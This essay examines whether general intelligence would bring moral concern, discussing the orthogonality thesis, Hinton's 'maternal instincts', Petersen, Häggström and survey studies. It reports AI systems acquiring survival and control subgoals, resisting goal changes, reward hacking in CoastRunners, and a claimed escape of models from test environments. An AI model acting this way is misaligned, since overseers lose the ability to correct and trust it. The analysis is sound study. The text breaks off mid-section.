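# Would General Intelligence Bring Empathy With It? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Burden of Proof

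## The claim that intelligence brings empathy, and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and plan well across many kinds of task. Humans have a fair amount of it, and several companies are trying to build machines with more, up to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one in nearly every field. People disagree about whether such a machine would care what happened to anybody. The emergence claim is that concern for others will arrive along with intelligence, without anyone designing it in. Others reply that a system will use its intelligence to pursue whatever goals it has, so anyone who wants a machine to care about people will have to design it to.

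In an *Arab News* column of 1 October 2026, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh made an everyday version of the hopeful case. He thinks public discussion dwells too much on catastrophe, and he gives three reasons why something better is possible. First, in his opinion, the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful, because they see more readily how cruelty harms its victims and, in the end, themselves. Second, a mind far beyond ours might likewise discover that violence and domination are inefficient or self-defeating. Third, nobody has ever observed intelligence at that scale, so the fear that power would corrupt it may be a projection by humans, who evolved under scarcity and tribal competition.

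These reasons are in tension. If our evolutionary past makes human aggression a poor guide to machines, it makes human kindness a poor guide too, so the clever, generous people Rafizadeh knows are not evidence for his claim. He also says that his definition of intelligence is "not the traditional one", and then associates high intelligence with an aversion to unnecessary suffering. If that aversion is part of what he means by intelligence, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about a machine that is only very good at prediction and planning. Otherwise, the link is a factual claim, and his column supports it only with a personal impression.

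### Intelligence, goals and three things called empathy

A definition of intelligence that leaves out kindness is more useful, because whether intelligent beings are kind can then be settled by evidence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent's ends can be final goals, which it wants for their own sake, or instrumental goals, which it wants because they serve other goals. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which many people do although nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

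The distinction matters for the argument that cruelty is inefficient. A machine that avoided violence because it was inefficient would have peace as an instrumental goal, and would have a reason to keep the peace only as long as peace served its other goals. Most people who hope that a machine will be kind have much more than this in mind.

"Empathy" is an even looser term. A confidence trickster selling worthless bonds to a widow notices that she is lonely, distrusts banks and warms to a man who remembers her grandchildren's names, and he shapes his story to suit. He is using cognitive empathy, which is working out what another being thinks or feels. When she cries over her late husband, his own throat may tighten. That is affective empathy, which is feeling something like what another being feels because that being feels it. It won't necessarily stop him from taking her money, since he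 can relieve his discomfort by changing the subject. He is attentive to her only to make the sale, so he lacks moral concern, which means wanting another being to fare well for its own sake and acting on that.

Cognitive empathy is the most likely of these three capacities to come with general intelligence, because it is prediction applied to people. A machine that could not tell what people were thinking would be bad at many tasks. But the emergence claim is about moral concern, and the trickster illustrates that someone can read other minds well and lack it. One example cannot show how common such people are.

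### Must, usually and may

The emergence claim comes in three strengths, and so does its denial.

| Strength | Emergence claim | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A generally intelligent system must come to have moral concern. | Intelligence never brings moral concern unless someone designs it in. |
| Likelihood | Such systems usually come to have it. | Such systems usually do not. |
| Possibility | Such a system may come to have it. | Such a system may fail to. |

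A single indifferent genius would refute the claim that intelligence must bring concern for others. The trickster does not quite refute it, because he may love his daughter, and a defender can always reply that he is not intelligent enough. The claim that intelligence usually brings concern is about frequencies, so individual villains would not refute it, however many there were. But it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which systems it covers. The practical reading is that concern usually comes with intelligence in the machines people are likely to build, by the methods they are likely to use, and not in every imaginable mind.

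The two possibility statements are compatible, since one machine could come to care unaided while another, just as intelligent, never did. Establishing either statement therefore doesn't help answer the practical question of how likely a machine is to come to care unaided.

The best-known version of the denial is Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at each point on the graph. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so a superintelligent machine might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. He allows some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one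 that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

In the table's terms, the thesis is a possibility statement. Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That claim is about what builders are likely to end up with, so it needs separate support.

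People on both sides defend a possibility and then conclude something stronger. Rafizadeh asks whether it is "at least plausible" that a vast intelligence would find cruelty self-defeating. In his last paragraph, he writes that the most intelligent system "would not be the one that conquers and harms". He makes the gentle future he describes conditional and grants that catastrophe remains possible, but his conclusion is still far more definite than anything he argued for.

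The same slide occurs in more careful writing on the other side. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), start from the premise that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal. They infer that knowing how intelligent an AI agent is should give "no diagnostic information" about its goals. This does not follow. Snow can fall in any month of a northern spring, but knowing the month still helps predict snow. A few paragraphs earlier, Myers and Everett observe that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and good values, and such a correlation would make intelligence diagnostic.

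Kornetzke (2026), writing outside the academic debate in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, complains that fearful writers jump from a machine being vastly more intelligent than us to its exterminating us, as though the steps between were self-evident. He shares the worry but points out that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity could negotiate, deter, manipulate, make itself indispensable or simply leave the planet. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't support the emergence claim, because a machine could do all of these things without caring about anybody.

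### Concern for whom

The claim that intelligence must bring concern for others leaves open whom that concern would cover, and the answer makes a large difference to how people would fare. Rafizadeh writes of reducing suffering without specifying whose. A machine might care only about its own kind, meaning its copies and other machines. It might instead care about all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, or about humans in particular.

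Human history gives some idea of how those who care about their own kind treat outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports a talk in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton traced human tribalism, including our readiness to be "extremely nasty to the other tribe", to millions of years of competition between warring bands. Humans are capable of deep moral concern but also extend very little of it to chickens. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton told the audience at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that we think ourselves more intelligent than chickens and so do not regard them as deserving rights.

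A machine concerned for all sentient beings would have no special reason to put people first. It might weigh the suffering of farm animals alongside the wishes of farmers and act on the result. Even so, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that care for sentient life in general may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will be good for humanity needs it to have either a particular concern for people or a general concern whose conclusions happen to suit humans.

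### Hinton's proposal to build the concern in

Hinton wants AI to be concerned for humans, and he does not expect that concern to arise by itself. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on artificial neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In August 2025, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into their models. According to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan's CNN report of the talk, Hinton expects any smart AI system to quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He argued that keeping such a system submissive will fail because it will be much smarter than the people trying to control it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

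Rafizadeh's column describes this proposal correctly, but the proposal fits the opposite view. Nobody would need to engineer an instinct that came automatically with intelligence. Hinton argues that intelligence brings a drive for survival and control, and that somebody must add the care. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports his complaint that the companies are all pursuing more intelligence when there is much more to a being than that.

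Hinton argued in Tenerife that a machine able to rewrite its own code would not want to delete its maternal instinct. A mother may long to sleep while her child is crying, he said, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the child would suffer. Bostrom had made the general argument in 2012. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. A machine that already cares about others therefore has a reason to keep caring. But an indifferent machine has the same sort of reason to stay indifferent, which counts equally against the hope that it will become kind as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom does allow exceptions. For instance, an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it with a bargain.

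Hinton has no method for carrying out his proposal. He told the Las Vegas audience that he was unsure how developers could do it technically, and BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" at a conference in Toronto in 2026. Other speakers at the 2025 Las Vegas conference disliked the idea itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and the head of the start-up World Labs, thought it was the wrong framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI to trying to instil human values.

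A year later, Hinton repeated at the same conference that developers must make AI "care about us more than they care about themselves". By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) also quotes Ben Goertzel, whose 2010 essay criticised the case for expecting catastrophe. Goertzel described the models as amoral rather than evil, saying they were only trying to complete their goals.

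### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people unfamiliar with this debate already lean towards the emergence claim. Myers and Everett tested this intuition in nine studies and pre-registered them all, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. They report 3,895 participants in total, though the samples they list add up to 3,913. The participants in the five main studies were British adults recruited online.

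In one study, 695 people read a description of either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. The description said that experts had rated the man or machine extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. People who read the high-intelligence descriptions gave higher morality ratings than those who read the low-intelligence ones, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in those ratings once other factors were set aside. In a second study, 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that sharply raised either intelligence or morality. A leap in intelligence raised the morality ratings for both, but the increase was 0.89 points larger for the machine on a seven-point scale.

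"Moral" could mean only well informed about morality, so the next two studies split it into moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). Myers and Everett also told participants to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. This definition is close to Bostrom's and should have discouraged participants from inferring kindness from intelligence.

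People still linked the machine's intelligence to its moral motivation. Among 353 participants, the difference between high and low intelligence accounted for about 50% of the variation in competence ratings, on the same measure as before, and 16% in motivation ratings. When another 362 read about a sudden rise in intelligence, their ratings of the machine's moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation, roughly twice the effect for Tom. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people what the rise in intelligence would change. Participants expected motivation to increase by 0.92 standard deviations for the machine and 0.89 for the man, and competence to increase by 1.25 for each. They also expected the more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results on danger varied across studies. In one, greater intelligence made the machine seem slightly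 less dangerous, and in two others it had no clear effect.

The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because the participants were judging a few paragraphs of fiction. One of the three motivation questions was also partly about whether the agent would be unbiased and impartial, which participants may have read as a question about accuracy. Some may also have assumed that a company able to make a brilliant machine would take care to make a decent one. Myers and Everett doubt this because their stories attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone.

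The studies measure what people believe about machines. Those beliefs could be right, but people formed them from a short description of an imaginary system, under a definition of intelligence that didn't mention kindness. The fact that so many people naturally expect a brilliant machine to be kind is therefore weak evidence that it would be.

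## Whether reasoning alone leads to moral concern

The oldest argument for the emergence claim doesn't depend on how people evolved or on how companies train their models. It is about reasoning itself. If it works, it supports the strongest version of the claim, that a sufficiently intelligent machine must come to care about others. It has four steps:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. This view is moral realism.
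2. A good enough reasoner will discover the moral truths.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. This view is motivational internalism.
4. The moral truths require concern for others, humans included.

Suppose a machine wants to make as many paperclips as possible and people are in its way. According to this argument, the machine would work out that killing them is wrong, much as it might work out that a large number is prime, and this would make it reluctant to kill them. If any step is false, the machine might kill them anyway. There might be no moral facts to discover, or the machine might miss them, or know them and not care, or find that morality doesn't protect people.

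It is fairly easy to believe that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths there are. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would have to be good. Yet when Dung introduces the problem to general readers, he begins with the thought that a smarter person should reason better about everything, including morality. A defender can add that clever people discover truths about numbers, which nobody can see or touch either. But a mathematician who adopts a false principle will often run into a contradiction eventually. Someone who believes that only the pain of redheads matters may never run into one, so reasoning can make his opinions more consistent without making them any truer.

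### Whether consistency is enough

Some philosophers think that consistency requires any agent to be moral. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, traces to Immanuel Kant the idea that any agent seeking a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical, and thinks that Christine Korsgaard has perhaps defended it best. A liar, for instance, relies on other people to tell the truth, and so makes an exception of himself that he cannot justify. In Alan Gewirth's version, as summarised in Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, every agent must follow a principle of consistency that commits it to respecting the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If Kant or Gewirth is right, a machine could arrive at morality just by reasoning about what it is to act.

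In a reply to Korsgaard that Petersen reports, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Caligula seems able to pursue this goal without contradicting himself. He could even accept that anyone who shared his tastes would have the same reason to torture him. A Kantian has to find a contradiction in Caligula's outlook, and philosophers still disagree about whether there is one.

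Derek Parfit tried to show that a goal can be irrational even when the person who has it is right about the facts. He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a future Tuesday. This man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt and that he will mind when the day comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. If so, covering the world in paperclips at the expense of every creature that can feel may be irrational too, and a superintelligence would presumably avoid irrational goals. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) group Parfit with the utilitarian Peter Singer as philosophers who hope that the ability to reason about means might lead to real moral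 insight.

Bostrom takes no stand on whether the preference is irrational. He needs only to show that it isn't necessarily unintelligent, since the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Petersen doubts this, borrowing an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to find a way to force herself to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. That is bad planning by Bostrom's own standard, because Bostrom holds that an agent has reason to keep its final goals as they are.

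Street was defending indifference to future Tuesdays. She also described a person whose psychology changes every Tuesday, so that he feels pain that day but doesn't mind it, and Petersen agrees that this person could be coherent. Hortense's trouble is that what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she wants on Tuesday. A machine that wants paperclips every day has no such conflict, so her case gives it no reason to want anything else.

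### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

Petersen therefore needs a longer argument, and he starts from the practical difficulty that nobody can write down a complicated goal in full. A programmer who tells a machine to maximise paperclips has not said whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap when used. Nor has she said whether a clip still counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. The machine will have to learn the details of its own final goal.

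It is hard to explain how an AI could learn a new final goal. If it revises the goal for a reason, the standard it used to judge the revision looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, its goal has changed without it learning anything. Petersen's answer in 2016 was that people do learn what they want. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and cheer to money, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. Petersen suggests that we test our vague goals for coherence, meaning how well they fit with one another and with what we know about the world. In his view, coherence is definite enough to guide us but too formal to be a goal itself. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still counted the puzzle among the main philosophical problems for anyone who hopes to teach machines our values.

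A machine that seeks coherence will want its plans to fit with those of its future selves. But software can copy itself, split and merge, so the machine will find no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that carries on the same project. Petersen thinks the same reasoning applies in reverse. The machine will see its designers as earlier stages of the project and try to fit its goal to theirs, which favours making paperclips that somebody can use. Even if its designer built it to take revenge on a former boss, it will notice that no sharp boundary separates her goals from other people's either. It will end up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

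The weakest part of this argument is the move back to the designers. A machine might study their wishes closely to settle whether staples count and still not care how the designers fared. Children often know exactly what their parents intended for them and want something else, without being confused about who they are. The machine would have to treat other people's goals as partly its own, and the lack of a sharp line between agents doesn't make it do that, because two agents can be clearly distinct even if there is no exact point where one ends and the other begins.

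Petersen acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to program in advance, such as maximising the number of objects of a specified alloy, shape and size. He also points out that several plausible claims are much less plausible when all of them have to be true. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%.

### From knowing what is right to wanting it

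David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If I learn that my glass contains poison, I put it down because I want to live. If Hume was right, a machine that learned that killing was wrong would refrain only if it already wanted to avoid doing wrong, or wanted something that killing would prevent. It could accept every moral truth without changing how it acts.

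Bostrom welcomes the support that Hume's view gives the orthogonality thesis but doesn't rely on it. If some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form such beliefs. Its builders might also make it so unlike a human mind that nothing in it worked as a belief or a desire, though it still pursued a goal. Even if anyone who fully understands a moral truth is bound to act on it, Bostrom argues, full understanding might require some faculty that prediction and planning don't, so a superb planner might lack it.

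Dung distinguishes understanding morality from being moved by it. He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do and at writing papers on ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about what the machine wants, and a machine that wants only paperclips might not act on its own moral advice. Motivational internalism seems to rule this out, because it connects judging that an act is right with being moved to do it. But philosophers have long argued about amoralists, who talk fluently about right and wrong and don't care. Internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could be like this. They say that she isn't making sincere moral judgements, because she either doesn't fully mean the words or lacks the concepts.

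The same would go for a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone. Internalists would say that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, and, as Dung remarks, this "is not comforting". A rationalist can reply that a superintelligence would surely have real moral understanding, the kind that moves people. That may be so, but internalism can't establish it. Even if genuine moral judgement requires motivation, a very intelligent machine might have both or neither. The rationalist also needs the causal claim that becoming intelligent enough makes a system care about what is right.

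Realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly split on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism, which denies that moral judgements must motivate. Dung adds that realists seem more likely than others to be externalists. If so, fewer specialists hold both views the argument needs than the separate figures suggest. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

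### From an ideal agent to one that could exist

The objections so far aim to show gaps in the rationalist argument. Armstrong tries to show directly that very intelligent agents could have almost any final goal. He sets aside a few awkward goals, much as Bostrom did, and starts with AIXI, the most intelligent agent anyone has described mathematically. This idealised agent weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No computer could run it, but in theory hardly any agent could do better at earning reward, whatever its designers chose to reward.

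We can learn little about machines from an agent that cannot exist, so Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent a goal and asking it to design the best machine for pursuing that goal in our universe. If it could succeed, the machine is physically possible, even though its designer isn't. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have the goal must say that the designer would fail, that no course of evolution or training could produce the machine, and that a rich and determined human society would fail even after a million years of trying. Armstrong considers these extraordinarily strong claims.

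He then asks what kinds of intelligent machine people could build, if they could build any. Human beings have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and he assumes that a machine could have any goal that a person has had. He adds that people will pursue an even wider range of goals under threat, since someone with a gun to his head will devote his whole intelligence to almost any task. So a programmer might combine a simple "gunman", which checks progress towards a goal, with an intelligent "hostage" whose goal is to survive, and the whole program would pursue the gunman's goal.

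For machines beyond the human level, his best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what a given action would lead to. A much less intelligent agent with a nasty goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that served the goal best. Together they would make a superintelligent system with a nasty goal. Anyone who claims that superintelligence must be kind therefore has to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would always mislead a questioner with bad intentions. Yet any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions, and correct predictions would help a cruel agent as much as a kind one.

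AIXI shows that great intelligence can serve any reward signal. Showing that it can serve any goal in the outside world takes further argument, because earning a reward is not quite the same as achieving a goal. Petersen notes that a machine rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips might learn to stare at photographs. This gives little support to the emergence claim, though, since a machine that stares at photographs of paperclips isn't concerned about anybody.

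A convinced rationalist can still reply that any system that planned well enough would grasp the moral truth and give up a wicked goal, so Armstrong's ideal designer would abandon its task halfway through. Armstrong sets aside the debate about moral realism and doesn't try to refute her. But she can't say this about AIXI as Hutter defined it, because it has no means of changing what it is rewarded for. She has to claim either that such a system wouldn't be intelligent or that nothing like it could be built. Denying that it is intelligent makes the emergence claim true by definition, and gives us no protection from a system that plans extremely well but doesn't count as intelligent. Denying that it could be built requires both realism and internalism in a very strong form, on which learning the moral truth changes what a physical system does, however it was built. Unless that is true, intelligence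 doesn't have to bring moral concern.

### From what is possible to what is likely

None of this settles how often intelligence would lead to moral concern in practice. Armstrong says his arguments don't "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He accepts that a real team would choose particular methods and aim for particular goals. He thinks designers should take the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

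Armstrong also argues against convergence, the claim that every superintelligence people designed would end up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to hold even if the designers knew about it and tried to prevent it, which he thinks is very unlikely. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that his arguments are weaker against the claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. If complete indifference to others were out of reach, the emergence claim would be true, even if superintelligences differed in every other respect.

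*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, separates three claims that are all called the orthogonality thesis. The first is that almost any goal could in principle go with high intelligence. The second is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The third and boldest is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so that a superintelligence is almost certain to be incompatible with human life. Some people reach the third claim by reasoning that most possible goals are incompatible with human life, but that would matter only if builders picked goals at random. The essay criticizes people for arguing for the first claim and then acting as though they had established one of the others.

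Gabriel and Ghazavi make the same mistake as Myers and Everett. They describe the thesis as the claim that any level of intelligence "is compatible with" any goal, then say that if it is correct, we should expect no correlation between a machine's intelligence and how well its values match ours.

It is hard to say how common the mistake is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* includes a small poll in which 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and the wording clearly made a difference. The essay also attributes some of the confusion to the original papers. Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He seems to mean that few combinations of intelligence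 and goals are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that all combinations are about equally likely.

Intelligent machines might usually turn out to be kind for several reasons. The essay's most important suggestion is that nearly all developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and that this may be no harder to achieve than anything else. Intelligence and good values would then go together because people had put the values in, which doesn't support the emergence claim. Another possibility is that complex behaviour requires consciousness, and that consciousness brings a drive towards happiness. This would support the emergence claim if the drive extended to other beings' happiness, but the essay says only that it could be true.

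In a more developed suggestion that Dung discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton proposes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, responsiveness to moral considerations could be a deep feature of generally intelligent systems, and hard to remove without damaging their other abilities. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. Dung replies that Railton's evidence is about abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. That is a good reply if "responding" to a moral consideration means only noticing it. If it includes being moved by it, Railton is making a claim about how minds develop, and testing that claim would require studying minds that learn, not just distinguishing abilities from goals.

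Dung offers some evidence from machines. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour with a reward function, and training makes the system better at earning a high score. Developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including pointless ones. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a system that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* for points. It went in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Skill and purpose seem independent in this case, but playing one video game takes very little general intelligence. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using an arbitrary reward function, and his argument may not cover systems trained in other ways.

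### Whether an intelligent machine would revise its goals

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its present goals, which counts against the idea that a machine with a bad goal might later reflect on it and give it up. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, works through the argument with a machine that wants paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its mind yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will nearly always lead to more paperclips, so the machine has reason to keep it even after considering the alternative carefully.

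Bostrom mentions some exceptions, including an agent that already wants to become an agent motivated by compassion, and one that drops part of a goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. Häggström imagines another, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip machine agrees, the stronger one will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip machine agrees at once because this will result in more paperclips.

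Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, collect cases in which a machine rewrites its goals so that others will trust it or stop threatening it. They conclude that the goals an intelligent machine can keep depend partly on its surroundings. But they think a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would face no such pressure, and they accept the orthogonality thesis in full for such a machine. No machine in their bargaining cases changes its goals because it has realised that other goals are better.

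Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this reasoning gets intelligence wrong. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, the kind humans have. They argue that people who fear superintelligence use both ideas without noticing, assuming general intelligence when they predict that machines will escape our control and instrumental intelligence when they say that a machine could have any goal. A person raised to count grains of sand could think about whether it was worth doing and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that far surpassed us in every other kind of thinking could not do the same. They grant that a merely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if somebody designed or used it badly.

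Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that we have, but he thinks it would rarely change them. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go that realises it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and they ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answers that intelligence involves avoiding false beliefs as well as finding true ones, so a very intelligent machine would be less likely than we are to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone would be bad in itself is false, and the machine will correctly reject it. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the machine may well agree that the killing would be bad, but carry on because it cares only about Go.

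This reply assumes that no action is bad independently of anyone's goals, or at least that such badness would not change what the machine does. Häggström recognises the problem and uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the three claims that would together defeat his argument: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. If all three were true, the paperclip machine would give up paperclips. Häggström also admits that his defence is slightly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal, he answered that a machine that did so had never really had that goal. This answer assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which a rationalist would deny.

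Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans revise their goals. Häggström suspects that we do so because we are confused about what we want, and thinks a machine might see its own goals more clearly. He could be right about a machine with a precise, written goal. If builders instead trained a machine on examples without writing down a goal, its aims might be as vague as ours, leaving it no clear standard for rejecting a change to them. That would make it easier for the machine to become kind, or to stop being kind.

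Häggström ends with a picture he credits to Armstrong, in which every possible final goal is a spot on a landscape and the agent's present goal is a ball. As the agent reflects, the ball may roll until it comes to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the ball can come to rest almost anywhere, whereas if the Tall Order is true, the whole landscape slopes down to one hollow, the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be a moderate number of hollows, in which case developers would have to start the ball on a slope that led to a good one. Even with several hollows, intelligence would usually bring concern for others if most of the places where developers are likely to start the ball sloped towards it, but neither side has shown which way those places slope.

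### Putting numbers on the argument

A machine that discovered the moral truth might still destroy us. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considered what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. A machine that acted on it would have reason to convert all the matter it could reach into the form that produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and using almost all of the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure. A machine that dismantled us for this reason would have a great deal of moral concern, so the emergence claim would be true of it.

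Häggström doubts the Tall Order but thinks that a careful person should give it some probability between zero and one. The following illustration shows how such a calculation might go. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that moral realism is true. If it is, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a superintelligence would discover the moral truths, then a 0.4 chance that discovering them would move it to act, and finally a 0.5 chance that acting on them would protect human beings. The chance that intelligence protects us by this route is then

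0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.084, or about 8%.

Someone who found each step fairly plausible might be surprised that the result is only 8%, and even that could be too high. Each number has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones are true, which is easy to forget. Dung's remark that realists tend to be externalists suggests that anyone confident of realism should perhaps be less confident about motivation. If the chance of motivation given realism and discovery is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the result falls to about 4%. The calculation may also leave out a step. Under internalism, a moral judgement need only move an agent somewhat, so a machine could feel a slight reluctance to kill people and do it anyway. If there is an even chance that the moral motive would outweigh the machine's other motives, the original 8% also falls to about 4%.

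The figure could equally be too low. On some views the steps are not independent. If moral truths are truths about what reason requires of any agent, as Kantians believe, then a superb reasoner would be well placed to discover them and quite likely to act on them. Someone who understood realism this way might raise the probability of discovery to 0.9 and that of motivation to 0.8, which would make the result about 22%. Almost any claim can also look improbable if it is divided into enough steps and each is given a probability below one. Finally, the calculation counts only cases in which moral realism is true. Petersen's machine, which becomes ethical by making its goals coherent, may not need moral realism, and neither would a machine that came to care about people because it understood how they felt.

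## Whether understanding other minds leads to caring about them

Ilya Sutskever thinks that empathy may emerge because we "model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he considers the most efficient way to model them. He made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, where he also said that companies should try to build an AI that cares about sentient life. He mentioned both the empathy that people feel for animals and the existence of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. If he is right, a machine that had to predict people efficiently might come to care about them without discovering any moral truths.

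Sutskever says only that there is "a case to be made" that care for sentient life is the easier goal, partly because he expects the AI itself to be sentient. A few minutes later, he says such care still "needs to be achieved". He also tells Patel that evolution has built in our social desires, such as wanting others to think well of us, and that he doesn't know how. The genome could connect a reward to a smell, since a smell is a chemical, but the brain has to work out our social standing from many clues. Wanting to be admired is different from empathy, so this doesn't contradict his earlier suggestion. But if evolution had to build in one, it may have had to build in the other too.

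### How a selfish learner could come to mind another's pain

Using one circuit for both of us might explain how I can tell that you are in pain, but not why I would mind. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes a mechanism that would explain why, though he calls his argument "pretty speculative".

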